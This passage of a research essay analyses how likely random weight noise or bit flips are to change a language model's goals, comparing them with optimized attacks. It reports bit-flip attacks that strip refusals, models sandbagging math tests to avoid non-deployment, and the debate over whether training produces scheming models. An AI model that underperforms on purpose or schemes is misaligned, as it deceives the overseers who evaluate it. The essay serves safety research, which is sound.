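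Peng and colleagues found that abilities decline gradually as noise increases, and that only refusal has a flat region with a steep edge. Chen and colleagues found flat regions for abilities as well, and they attribute the disagreement to scoring. A score based on the probability of the right answer falls smoothly, while a score based only on whether the final answer is right doesn't change until another answer becomes more probable. The model may therefore be changing internally even where the score is flat.

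The width of the flat regions matters more for our question than their shape. In the Llama and Qwen models that Chen and colleagues tested, refusal withstood about as much noise as general ability did, so noise strong enough to remove one would usually remove the other. In their Mistral model, refusal failed at much lower noise levels, so a random change of intermediate size would leave the model generally capable but willing to help with harmful requests. Larger models tolerated more noise of every kind. The flat regions of Qwen2.5-32B were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-weight version, and the version with half a billion weights hardly had any.

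Training can shrink these regions or remove them. *HarmRLVR* (2025) describes a model that complied with only 2.5 percent of harmful requests and kept refusing over a wide range of noise. After it was trained to be harmful, it complied at a high rate almost regardless of the noise. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a way to repair a Qwen2.5-7B model's refusals after further training. The repaired model resisted noise better than models repaired by two older methods. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also describes a flat interior and an abrupt edge, based on an average over 100 random directions.

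These results are all averages over random directions, and a few directions can be much worse. *AsFT* (2025) reports that a model can move far along the direction of its own safety training without becoming unsafe, but becomes unsafe after a short move along harmful directions.

### Abilities that a model was hiding

Noise can also improve a model's scores if the model was deliberately underperforming on a test, which is called sandbagging. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. Some of their models were told to answer wrongly. Others were trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. One model, Mistral Large, was told to do its best but came across a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at math.

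Tice and colleagues added noise to the weights at about 100 strengths, five times each, and divided the best score by the score without noise. On grade-school math, the ratios were:

| Model | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio when trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Instructions | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | Instructions | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Missing password | 5.00 | 1.00 |
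| Mistral Large | Note about deployment | 1.52 | 1.08 |

Some gains on multiple-choice tests were larger, such as Phi-3-medium's tenfold improvement on science questions. But a model that picks wrong answers on purpose scores below chance, so noise could raise its score just by making it guess. Guessing rarely solves a math problem with a free-form answer, so the math results are better evidence that the models already had the ability.

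The ratios come from the best of about 500 altered models, so they do not measure how often a random change restores a hidden ability. Picking the best of many also favors ratios above 1, which may be why some models that were already trying improved slightly. The models became incoherent above a noise level of 0.01.

Without noise, Mistral Large behaved somewhat like a model that wanted to be deployed, and with the right noise it solved about 50% more problems. A simpler explanation than a changed goal is that the noise disrupted whatever connected the note to the wrong answers, while most of the model's mathematical ability survived. Someone who saw only the two sets of answers might still conclude that its goal had changed.

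### Why a restraint is easier to lose than a goal is to gain

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the request as harmful, let that recognition affect its answer, and keep refusing as it writes. Damage to any one of these steps can be enough to make it comply. The altered model that Coalson and colleagues examined seems to have failed after the first step, since it apparently still recognized the requests as harmful.

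A simple model shows how lopsided this can be. Say that a mechanism has k parts, that all of them must work, and that a random change breaks each part independently with probability p. Say also that building a new mechanism takes k parts, and that a random change gets each one right with probability q. Then:

chance of losing the old mechanism = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of building the new one = q^k

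Suppose a mechanism needs all ten of its parts, and random weight changes have an independent 1 percent chance of breaking each existing part or creating each missing one. The chance of losing the mechanism is then 9.6 percent, and the chance of building one is 1 in 10^20.

In real networks, the old mechanism is harder to break than this suggests, because they have backups and dilute small errors, which is why refusal survives so much noise. A new mechanism may also be easier to form. If nine of its ten parts already exist, the chance rises from 1 in 10^20 to 1 in 100. A chatbot can already plan, persuade and write code for whatever end the user has in mind, so a new goal would not have to start from nothing. How much more likely random changes are to break the old mechanism than to form a new one depends almost entirely on how many parts would be missing, which nobody knows.

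The experiments, though limited, fit the general picture. Random changes removed refusals and sandbagging. They did not restore refusals to the harmful model in *HarmRLVR*, even though its predecessor had been trained to refuse. When a random change seemed to add something, as with the hidden math ability, the model had already learned it in training, and the change only removed an obstacle to using it.

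Even frequent losses of restraint would therefore be weak evidence that coherent goal changes are frequent too.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments with random weight changes measured accuracy, perplexity and refusal. None of the studies cited here tested whether randomly changed models had a consistent new goal.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same while behavior changes a lot. In Wang, Larson and colleagues' tests, at least 14 of the 64 flips that one search method ranked highest made Llama 2 7B give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of a set of multiple-choice questions, yet reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth. Huang and colleagues also mention in passing that DeepSeek's model sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a random flip.

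Perplexity is even less sensitive to rare behavior. Suppose a changed model gives one piece of text in every thousand a probability 1,000 times too low, and is otherwise unaffected. Its perplexity rises by a factor of

e^(ln(1000)/1000) ≈ 1.007

or 0.7 percent, which nobody would notice in a scan that looks for values above 100. And perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, so it says little about what the model would do if it were given a task and some freedom.

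Refusal comes closest to a measure of values, but researchers cannot use these tests, or those with chosen flips, to tell an obedient model from a malicious one. Huang and colleagues' software can repeat a chosen flip exactly, so a researcher could recreate altered models that kept their accuracy and see how they handle harmless tasks.

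## Why is an optimized change so much stronger than a random one of the same size?

Optimization can concentrate an entire weight change in the combination of weights that most affects a behavior. A random change of the same size spreads over billions of combinations, so hardly any of it goes into that one. The size of the resulting gap follows from geometry and does not depend on which behavior we choose.

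### The square root of n

Take some score for a behavior, such as the logarithm of the probability that a model names Mount Chimborazo as the world's highest mountain. If we raise one weight very slightly, the score rises or falls at a certain rate. The list of these rates, one for each of the model's n weights, is the gradient, g. When a change is small enough for the rates to stay constant, the effects of the separate weights add up:

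change in score = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

Here e₁ is the change in the first weight, e₂ the change in the second, and so on. The size of the whole change is its length r, which we get by extending Pythagoras's theorem to n dimensions:

r = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

The gradient also has a length, |g|, which we calculate the same way.

For a given length r, the most effective change moves every weight in proportion to its rate, and it raises the score by |g|r. In a random change of the same length, each weight typically moves by r/√n and is as likely to go down as up, so most of the terms in the sum cancel. The average square of each term is its rate squared times r²/n. For independent terms these squares add up to |g|²r²/n, and the square root of that is the typical effect:

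optimized change: |g|r

random change: about |g|r/√n

Suppose a model has only 100 weights, moving any weight by one unit changes the score by 1, and the whole change has length 1. The best change moves each weight by 0.1 in the helpful direction and raises the score by 10. A random change moves each weight by about 0.1 up or down, which is like tossing 100 coins. The numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, so the score changes by about 10 × 0.1 = 1. The optimized change is about ten times as strong, and this ratio is the square root of the number of weights.

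With 8 billion weights, an optimized change is about 90,000 times as strong as a typical random change of the same size. A random change with even 1 percent of the optimized effect would have to be almost 900 times as strong as a typical one, and the chance of that is below 1 in 10^170,000. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) proved that the best of N random changes is stronger than a typical one by a factor of about √(2 ln N), which is only about 5 for a million tries.

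These odds compare changes of equal length, but random changes can be much longer than optimized ones. If noise moves each of the n weights by a typical amount σ, its total length is σ√n, which grows with the size of the model. As Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko point out, this growth cancels out the shrinking share of the noise that goes in the useful direction, so the typical effect is σ|g| however large the model is. Random noise can therefore match an optimized change if it is about 90,000 times as long, and the previous section showed that models can still work after a lot of noise is added.

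### Harmless behaviors have the same gap

The length of the gradient appears in both results, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. The ratio is √n whether the score measures false answers, refusals, skill at Sudoku or the pursuit of a different goal. As long as the rates stay constant, half of all random changes push the score in the wanted direction. Finding that optimized changes moved a model toward a new goal 90,000 times more strongly than random ones would be a normal result for any behavior, not evidence that goals are especially hard to change.

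In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles using only random changes. At each step they made 30 copies of the model, added different noise to each, and scored the copies on 800 puzzles. They then moved the original model's weights by an average of the 30 noise patterns, counting a pattern positively if its copy scored above average and negatively otherwise.

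For every unit a single noise pattern moves the model in the useful direction, it moves the model about √n units, or 84,000, in irrelevant ones. Averaging over 30 patterns keeps the useful part and divides the rest by √30, which still leaves about 15,000 irrelevant units for each useful one, yet the model got better at Sudoku. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), which also used 30 copies per step, notes that earlier work had needed 10,000 or more for much smaller models. So random changes can be useful even though optimized changes are far stronger, at least when someone scores each random change.

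The same geometry applies to restraints such as refusal. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers a model whose safety depends on only k independent combinations of its n weights. A random change then puts about k/n of its squared length into those combinations. If refusal depended on 1,000 combinations in a model with 8 billion weights, that share would be 1 in 8 million. This may partly explain why refusals survive so much random noise.

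### The parallel with altered pictures

Researchers had already studied this gap in the inputs to image classifiers. An optimized change too small to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture, while random noise has to be clearly visible to do the same. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, treated a picture as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A boundary in this space separates, for example, pictures classified as cauliflowers from those classified as artichokes. They proved that if the boundary is nearly flat, random noise must be about √n times as long as the shortest change that crosses the boundary, where n is now the number of pixel values. For the photographs they used, √n was about 400.

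If the attacker can search only m of the n directions, chosen at random, the shortest successful change becomes √(n/m) times as long. They tested this on four combinations of network and dataset, and the average results were within 10 percent of the prediction, even with only 1 percent of the directions available.

For weights, this would mean that an attacker who could use only 1 percent of the directions would get a change just ten times weaker. In a model with 8 billion weights, the optimized change would still be about 9,000 times as strong as a random one. That may help explain why some of the attacks on refusal still worked when Coalson and colleagues limited the search to a small fraction of the bits.

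Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected the distance to a boundary with the chance that noise crosses it. For a flat boundary,

chance of crossing = Φ(−d/σ)

where d is the distance to the boundary, σ is the typical noise in each pixel value, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part follows a bell curve of width σ, however many pixels the picture has.

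Suppose noise of 0.1 makes a classifier mislabel 1 percent of the noisy copies of a small color picture with 3,072 pixel values. The formula puts the boundary 0.23 away from the original picture, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is, even though the classifier labels 99 percent of those copies correctly.

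When Ford and colleagues measured both quantities in real classifiers, most pictures fell close to the formula's prediction. In one case, the classifier mistook 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a picture for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest error of this kind, and a search found one at 0.189. The distance depends a lot on which error is sought, since a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

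Chen and colleagues extended this comparison to weights. They moved the weights of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the same distances in random directions and in the worst direction an optimizer could find. The random directions produced the flat regions described earlier. In the worst direction, even the smallest move they tried eliminated every ability they measured.

### How distance affects the odds

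To apply the formula to weights, let d be the length of the shortest weight change that produces the behavior and σ the noise in each weight. If the behavior appears once its score has risen by s, then d = s/|g|. The gradient's length, |g|, therefore affects how often random changes succeed, even though it canceled out of the ratio between optimized and random changes.

The odds are extremely sensitive to d. Here they are for σ = 0.005, the noise level that Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used to study language models of different sizes:

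| Distance to the boundary (d) | d/σ | Chance that random noise crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.03 | 6 | 1 in a billion |
| 0.05 | 10 | 8 in 10^24 |

Moving the boundary from 0.01 to 0.05 makes a random change about 3 × 10^21 times less likely to cross it. A behavior with its boundary at 0.01 would turn up in about 1 of every 44 random changes, while one with its boundary at 0.05 would practically never turn up. An attacker would barely notice the difference, because both distances are tiny compared with the total length of noise at this level, which is about 450 in a model with 8 billion weights. In both cases, the optimized change is 90,000 times as strong as a random one of the same length.

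For a fixed amount of noise, a smaller successful attack means that random changes succeed more often, because the boundary must be closer. If the boundary is flat, an attack that needs only a tiny change is therefore also a sign that a random change could do the same, though people tend to read it as a sign of how special the attack's change is.

### Where the straight-line picture fails

The derivation assumes steps so small that the gradient hardly changes along the way, but bit flips are not that small. Galil and colleagues note that flipping the sign of a weight θ changes it by −2θ, so flipping the weight of 0.0234375 from the earlier example moves it by about 0.047. If that flip alone produced some behavior, we would know only that the boundary is no more than 0.047 away. With σ = 0.005, the flat-boundary formula then gives a random change anywhere from about a 3 in 10^21 chance to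 a one in two chance of producing the behavior.

Training also removes the gradient of whatever it optimizes. Once a model is about as good at a task as small changes can make it, the gradient of its score on that task is close to zero, and curvature determines what a change does. The loss is then

loss = ½ × curvature × r²

where the curvature depends on the direction. The worst change goes in the direction of greatest curvature, while a random one meets the average over all n directions. If every direction curved equally, the worst change would do no more harm than a random one. If only one direction curved, it would do n times as much, or 8 billion times in our example. For damage to trained abilities, the gap could therefore be anywhere between these extremes. A behavior that training never rewarded or punished will usually still have a gradient.

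Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested how large a weight change can be before the straight-line approximation fails in a model with half a billion weights. They added a noise pattern to the original weights and, separately, subtracted the same pattern from them. If the two changes have opposite effects, the gradient is responsible, and if both do harm, curvature is. The gradient dominated only when σ was around 0.0001, and on one science test it did not dominate at any noise level. The noise in the table above is 50 times as strong, so the table's probabilities illustrate the formula and are not estimates for a real model.

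In the model of Dailey and colleagues, doubling the noise doubles the typical gain or loss from the gradient but quadruples the average harm from curvature, to which every curved direction contributes. In their Sudoku training, nearly all the noisy copies eventually did worse than the model they came from. The training still worked because the better and worse copies differed in informative ways, and the averaged step was much shorter than any copy's noise.

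This matters because a coherent goal change requires the model to keep its abilities. An optimized change can cross a boundary with little movement in irrelevant directions, while a random change that crosses the same boundary also moves the weights a huge amount in those directions. At σ = 0.005, the Qwen model that Chen and colleagues tested had already lost about half of its coding score. A random change of that size might turn the model toward a new goal but leave it too damaged to pursue that goal well.

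The square-root rule also assumes that both changes can move every weight, but a bit-flip attack moves only a few. Suppose every possible flip shifted the score by the same amount, half of them up and half down. A search could choose k flips that all raise the score, for a total of k times the effect of one flip. The effects of k random flips would partly cancel, leaving about √k times the effect of one. With 25 flips, the chosen set would have only about five times the effect of a random set. The much larger gap in the bit-flip experiments must come mainly from flips that have far larger effects than others or that work only in combination.

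Networks are much more sensitive to changes in some weights than in others. When Galil and colleagues flipped the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers of one image classifier, its accuracy fell by 93.9 percent. When they chose the largest weight in the whole network instead, it fell by 0.13 percent. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting a few particular weights to zero was catastrophic in all five language models tested, while zeroing the weights with the largest values had no effect in the two models where the researchers checked. Springer and colleagues cite a similar result in which changing a specific 3 percent of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while changing a random 3 percent did almost nothing.

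How unevenly the gradient is spread across the weights doesn't alter the typical effect of adding noise to every weight, which depends only on the gradient's total length, but it matters a great deal for single flips. If only one weight in 8 billion had a nonzero gradient, a random flip would have the full effect once in 8 billion times and otherwise do nothing. The gap between optimized and random flips would then depend on how rare the sensitive weights are.

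Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless, so the weight change that does the damage is neither random nor aimed at refusals. Springer and colleagues developed their random-change calculation partly to show that it fails for further training. In their account, the first steps of training may avoid the combinations of weights that safety depends on, but curvature then bends the path toward them. Under their assumptions, movement into those combinations grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that movement, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

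Chen and colleagues found that the effect of an optimized change depends on the training data. Moving a model toward its developer's own later version was about as safe as moving it in a random direction. Training on a general set of instructions moved the weights in a more harmful direction, and ten training steps on harmful data removed refusals while leaving other abilities intact. Memory errors do not follow a gradient, so the random-change calculation fits them better than it fits further training.

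Boundaries can also bend. Fawzi and colleagues needed nearly flat boundaries for their proof but found sharp corners where the regions for different labels meet. Suppose a behavior requires ten independent changes at once, each with a flat boundary at 0.01. With σ = 0.005, the chance of all ten is 0.023^10, or about 4 in 10^17. The nearest model with the behavior is √10 × 0.01, or about 0.032, away, and a single flat boundary at that distance would give a chance of about 1 in 8 billion. The flat-boundary formula therefore overestimates the chance by a factor of about 3 million in this case.

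Assuming a single flat boundary can also underestimate the chance that a random change crosses one. The chance of crossing one boundary at 0.02 is 3 in 100,000, but with 1,000 such boundaries in independent directions, the chance of crossing at least one is 3 percent. A single flat boundary would be a poor model for the many improved variants that Gan and Isola found around large pretrained models.

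If we know how often random changes cross a boundary, we can infer how close it is, whatever its shape. Ford and colleagues use a theorem which implies that if 1 percent of noisy pictures are errors, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within 2.33σ of an error. The same holds for weights. If 1 percent of random changes produced a new goal, at least half of the randomly changed models would be within 2.33σ of a model with that goal. But an attacker who finds one such model nearby can't infer how often random changes produce the goal, because that depends on how many other sets of weights also produce it.

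## Can the probability of a rare change be read off from the gap?

No, because the probability depends on a number that the gap leaves out. For bit flips,

chance that k random flips succeed = number of working sets of k flips / number of all sets of k flips

The denominator is easy to calculate. A successful attack shows that the numerator is at least one, but it could be 10^150.

### One working set or 10^177

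Imagine a model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits each, and a behavior that takes 20 flips. The model has 64 billion bits, so the number of possible sets of 20 is

(6.4 × 10^10)^20 / 20! ≈ 5.5 × 10^197

If the attacker's set were the only one that worked, 20 random flips would succeed about once in 10^198 tries. The chance is much higher if other bits would have done just as well. In the last two rows of this table, a fixed share of all bits would serve at each of the 20 steps:

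| Bits that would serve | Working sets | Chance that 20 random flips work | Tries for a step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 in one set | 1 | 1 in 10^198 | about 230 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10^137 | 1 in 10^60 | about 20,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 × 10^177 | 1 in 10^20 | about 200 |

The last column assumes that the attacker can tell whether a flip helped, and undoes it if it didn't. If one bit in ten would work, the attacker needs about ten tries per flip, or 200 for 20 flips, while someone flipping 20 bits at random would need about 10^20 attempts. So the gap between searching and random flipping can be very large even when suitable bits are common, because the searcher keeps each success before looking for the next.

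The table also assumes that the same bits would work at every step. If each step needed its own kind of flip, the chance would be higher, because the flips could happen in any order and produce the same network. There are 20! orders, so 1 in 10^60 would become about 1 in 4 × 10^41.

Of the three figures, 1 in 10^198 rests on the least plausible assumption, though it looks the most rigorous. The reasoning behind it resembles an argument that SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, attributes to creationists. They count the possible states of something in biology, such as the sequence of amino acids in a protein, argue that hardly any of those states function, and conclude that chance could never have found one.

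### Signs that working sets are numerous

The best evidence comes from restricting the attacker's choice, which Coalson and colleagues did when they attacked the refusals of five models. Physical quirks of one memory chip determined which bits could change, so the restriction had nothing to do with how the models work. The attack still succeeded:

| Model | Harmful replies, any bits | Harmful replies, few bits allowed |
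|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (v1.3) | 94% (5 flips) | 91% (19 flips) |
| Llama 2 13B | 86% (18 flips) | 77% (20 flips) |
| Llama 3 8B | 87% (20 flips) | 70% (25 flips) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87% (13 flips) | 81% (20 flips) |
| Qwen2 7B | 93% (25 flips) | 69% (24 flips) |

The restriction made the attack somewhat worse. These five models lost an average of 3.3 points of accuracy, up from 1.5, and most needed more flips. But if each model had only a few sets of flips that worked, a restriction like this would almost certainly have excluded them all.

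As a rough estimate, suppose that a random 1 percent of bits can change. The chance that all the bits in a particular working set of 20 flips are permitted is then 0.01^20, or 1 in 10^40. For a search to have a one in two chance of finding a permitted set, the model would need at least 5 × 10^39 working sets. Dividing this by the number of possible 20-flip sets gives a minimum chance of about 1 in 10^158 that 20 random flips succeed. The restricted attack therefore raises the minimum by a factor of about 10^40, but the true chance could still be almost anything above it.

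Some flips found in one model also work in another. Coalson and colleagues took the flips they had found in Vicuna 7B (v1.5) and made them in Llama 2 7B, which has the same architecture and shares its early training. Llama 2 then gave harmful replies to 49 percent of requests, up from 1 percent, compared with 87 percent for flips chosen for Llama 2 itself. So Llama 2 has at least two quite different sets of flips that weaken its refusals. Flips transferred between less closely related models produced harmful replies to only 16 to 20 percent of requests.

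Roy and colleagues found something similar for trojans in image classifiers. They cite an estimate that only 0.05 percent of memory cells can be made to flip, and each chip has its own pattern of weak cells. Their trojans still worked on close to 90 percent of patched pictures with each of three chips. This is weaker evidence than the attack on refusals, because the researchers could choose which part of a network lined up with which weak cells, and the patch caused part of the effect.

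Guo and colleagues looked at where the bits that cause a model to collapse when flipped were located. In Llama 3.1 8B, many were in one component of a single layer. When the researchers excluded that component, their search found 18 more single flips that caused collapse, mostly in another layer. In a Gemma model, these bits clustered across layers 11 to 17. The number of known bits also depends on the search method. In an 8-bit Llama 3 model, two older methods found no single flip that caused collapse, while Guo and colleagues found 39.

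Random flips show how far such a count can fall below the true number. Guo and colleagues found 52 bits in the 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B that could each push its exam score below chance when flipped. The model has about 128 billion bits, so the rate is at least 1 in 2.5 billion. But that count leaves out flips of the highest exponent bit, which is one of the 16 bits in each weight. If nearly all of those flips ruin the model, as Galil and colleagues' result suggests, the real rate is about 1 in 16, or 150 million times the minimum.

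Collapse is easy to cause because a model can break in many ways and it hardly matters what it does afterwards. Removing refusals while keeping abilities is harder, and changing goals coherently would presumably be harder still. We can infer little about how many sets of weight changes produce one behavior from how many produce another.

### What zero cases can prove

If attacks cannot tell us the rate, we could make many random changes and count how many produce a new goal. Suppose that n trials produce none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

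(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of 500 trials produces a new goal, p could still be as high as 0.6 percent. At that rate, a billion randomly altered copies would include 6 million with a new goal. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take 3 billion trials with no cases. At a minute per trial, one machine would need about 5,700 years.

The bound is useful for failures that are fairly common. *Rotated Robustness* describes a defense that spreads the influence of unusually large activations over many channels, so that no single weight matters as much. With this defense, no collapses occurred in 1,000 trials of random flips, so the rate is probably below 0.3 percent, compared with 5.2 percent in the undefended OPT-125M.

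Testing many flips at once can tighten the bound. The 500 trials on OPT-125M each made about 200,000 flips, or 100 million in total. If none of those trials had produced a new goal, and if a flip that changes the goal by itself would still do so alongside 200,000 others, then at most about 3 flips in 100 million would change the goal. The second condition is doubtful, because the other flips might break the model or undo the change.

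These bounds apply only to the kind of randomness the researchers simulated. They usually flip each bit independently, which *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) calls a first-order abstraction. In real hardware, one fault can corrupt a whole row of memory or a burst of neighboring bits. A single fault might therefore cause a particular set of 20 flips fairly often, even if independent flips would almost never produce that set.

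More elaborate statistics do not remove the need for many trials. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) derives a bound on how much a network's average error under random bit flips can exceed the error measured on a limited sample of flips and test inputs. This bound gives engineers what they need to know about accuracy, but a goal change in one copy out of a million would barely affect the average.

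The 3/n bound also assumes that the researchers would notice any goal change that happened. If they notice only a fraction d of the changes, the bound becomes 3/(nd). With 500 trials and a 1 percent chance of noticing each change, the rate could be as high as 60 percent.

Bayes's theorem gives the same answer in terms of odds. It says that a result shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how likely each of them made the result. Let one hypothesis be that a random change produces a new goal 1 time in 100, and the other that it does so 1 time in a billion. Suppose that 500 trials turn up no new goals:

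| Chance of noticing a goal change | Shift in the odds toward 1 in a billion |
|---|---|
| 100% | 152 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1% | 1.05 to 1 |
| 0% | none |

Studies with only perplexity or multiple-choice scores are near the bottom of this table. A reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before seeing these results should still think so afterward.

A large gap between optimized and random weight changes is only weak evidence about whether coherent goal changes are rare or fairly common, because the geometry of weight space produces a large gap for any behavior.

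### Measuring volume in weight space

Another approach is to estimate how much of the space of possible weights produces a given behavior. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network (the anchor) and move its weights in a straight line until its predictions differ from the anchor's by more than a set amount. In their main experiments, this is roughly the point where the altered network gives the anchor's predictions 1 percent less probability on average. The points they could reach this way in every direction form a region around the anchor. The region's local volume is the probability that the random weights from which training starts would already fall inside it.

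For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated this probability at 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a one followed by 360 million zeros. They compare it to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

The figure depends heavily on how the random network gets its weights. If we store 31 million weights at 32 bits each and set every bit by a coin toss, the chance of reproducing the trained network exactly is 1 in 2^(992 million), or about 1 in 10^(3 × 10^8). That is still about 10^(60 million) times the estimated chance of merely landing near the network by drawing starting weights. This is presumably partly because starting weights come from a narrow range, and training moved many of Pythia's weights well away from typical starting values. The estimated chance of landing near the network may also be much too low.

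Simple sampling does underestimate the volume, by millions of orders of magnitude. If r is the distance to the edge of the region in some direction, then with n weights

ordinary volume of the region ∝ average of r^n over all directions

Because of the exponent, slight differences in distance have a huge effect on volume. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the edge is 1 percent farther away contributes about 10^134,000 times as much volume. A few unusual directions therefore contribute nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them.

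A region shaped like a stretched ball, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half, has the same volume as a round ball with a radius of √10, or about 3.16. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the edge, which is about 1.41 in nearly every random direction. In 31 million dimensions, using 1.41 instead of 3.16 underestimates the volume by about 11 million orders of magnitude. The sampled distances would also agree closely, so they would not reveal the error.

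To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample more often from directions in which behavior changes slowly, then correct for having favored them. They identify these directions from information that training already records. The chance that their method overestimates by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so they treat larger estimates as more accurate. It is unclear how close their best estimates are to the true volume.

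The chance of drawing a network with a given behavior from scratch differs from the chance that random changes redirect a trained model, because an altered network starts with the grammar, facts and everything else that a network drawn from scratch would have to acquire by luck. If we add very little noise to Pythia's weights, nearly every copy will still behave like Pythia, whereas the probability of drawing such a network from scratch is 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8).

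Researchers could adapt the method to goal changes. They would need an anchor model that has the original model's abilities but pursues a different goal. They might be able to produce one by training. They would then estimate how often noise added to the original weights lands in the region around that anchor. The estimate would be a lower bound on the probability of a goal change, because models with the same new goal, or with other new goals, might also exist outside that region.

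### Counting goals

People have used a similar kind of counting to predict which goals an AI will get from training. The debate is mostly about scheming, which means behaving well in training as a way to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith sets out the argument. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now serves nearly all of them. Counted by their possible goals, more schemers than non-schemers do well, so training should, other things equal, produce a schemer.

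Carlsmith favors a vaguer version of the argument, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously. He estimated the overall probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on long, realistic tasks.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^(430 million) functions fit all 992 examples. Almost all of those functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, yet trained networks do learn to add.

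They think it is a mistake to treat every possible outcome as equally likely just because we know of no reason to favor one. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

They also describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data. These networks were usually close in weight space to the ones that ordinary training finds. The bad networks scored below 53 percent on a test where guessing gives 50, while the ordinary network scored 98.5 percent. So bad networks can exist very near a good one without ordinary training ever finding them. Scherlis and Belrose later estimated that a network spoiled in this way has a smaller local volume than a normal one, which may help explain why ordinary training misses it.

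Several commenters on the essay, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, thought it should have addressed a count of weight settings rather than a count of functions. A simple function needs fewer of a network's weights to have particular values than a complicated one does, so more weight settings produce it. Counting weight settings therefore favors simple functions, which is compatible with networks learning to add. Whether it also favors schemers depends on how simple scheming is for a network, and the commenters disagreed about that.

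The probability that a random weight change gives a model a different coherent goal depends on how much of the nearby weight space produces each goal. Counting goals doesn't measure this, so it can support opposite conclusions. Someone could argue that a random change is likely to produce a new goal because there are countless possible goals, or that it is certain not to because coherent goals of any kind are very rare among networks.

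*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the general problem with Bertrand's paradox, which shows that "random" has no definite meaning until we say how the choice is made. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

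If the weights change through random bit flips, and each bit is equally likely to flip, the probability of a new goal has a definite value, although we don't know it. The value would be different if noise were added to every weight, or if the flips came in bursts.

How networks store goals also matters. Belrose and Pope think of a goal as a pattern in behavior that comes from many habits, each active in particular situations. Some people instead picture a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that achieves goals, so that changing the slot's contents would immediately redirect all of the AI's abilities. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces this structure, because keeping the machinery general enough to serve any goal takes a lot of resources.

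The odds of a coherent goal change depend heavily on which view is right. If the goal were stored in a slot of 1,000 bits in a model of 64 billion, one random flip in 64 million would land in it. If most of those flips produced another usable goal, coherent goal changes would be rare, but ordinary accidents could still cause them. If the goal is instead spread over thousands of habits, a random flip might alter one habit and leave the others directed at the old goal. Redirecting them all would take many matching changes at once, and the odds would be closer to those in the table of working sets.

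### Estimating rare events without waiting for them

Some of the methods engineers use to estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe now work on small language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave random text to models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a model's top choice for the next piece of text would be a particular unlikely one. They ran each model about 4 billion times to find the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs. With so few, ordinary sampling would nearly always return zero, so it could not show whether the chance was 10^−10 or 10^−20.

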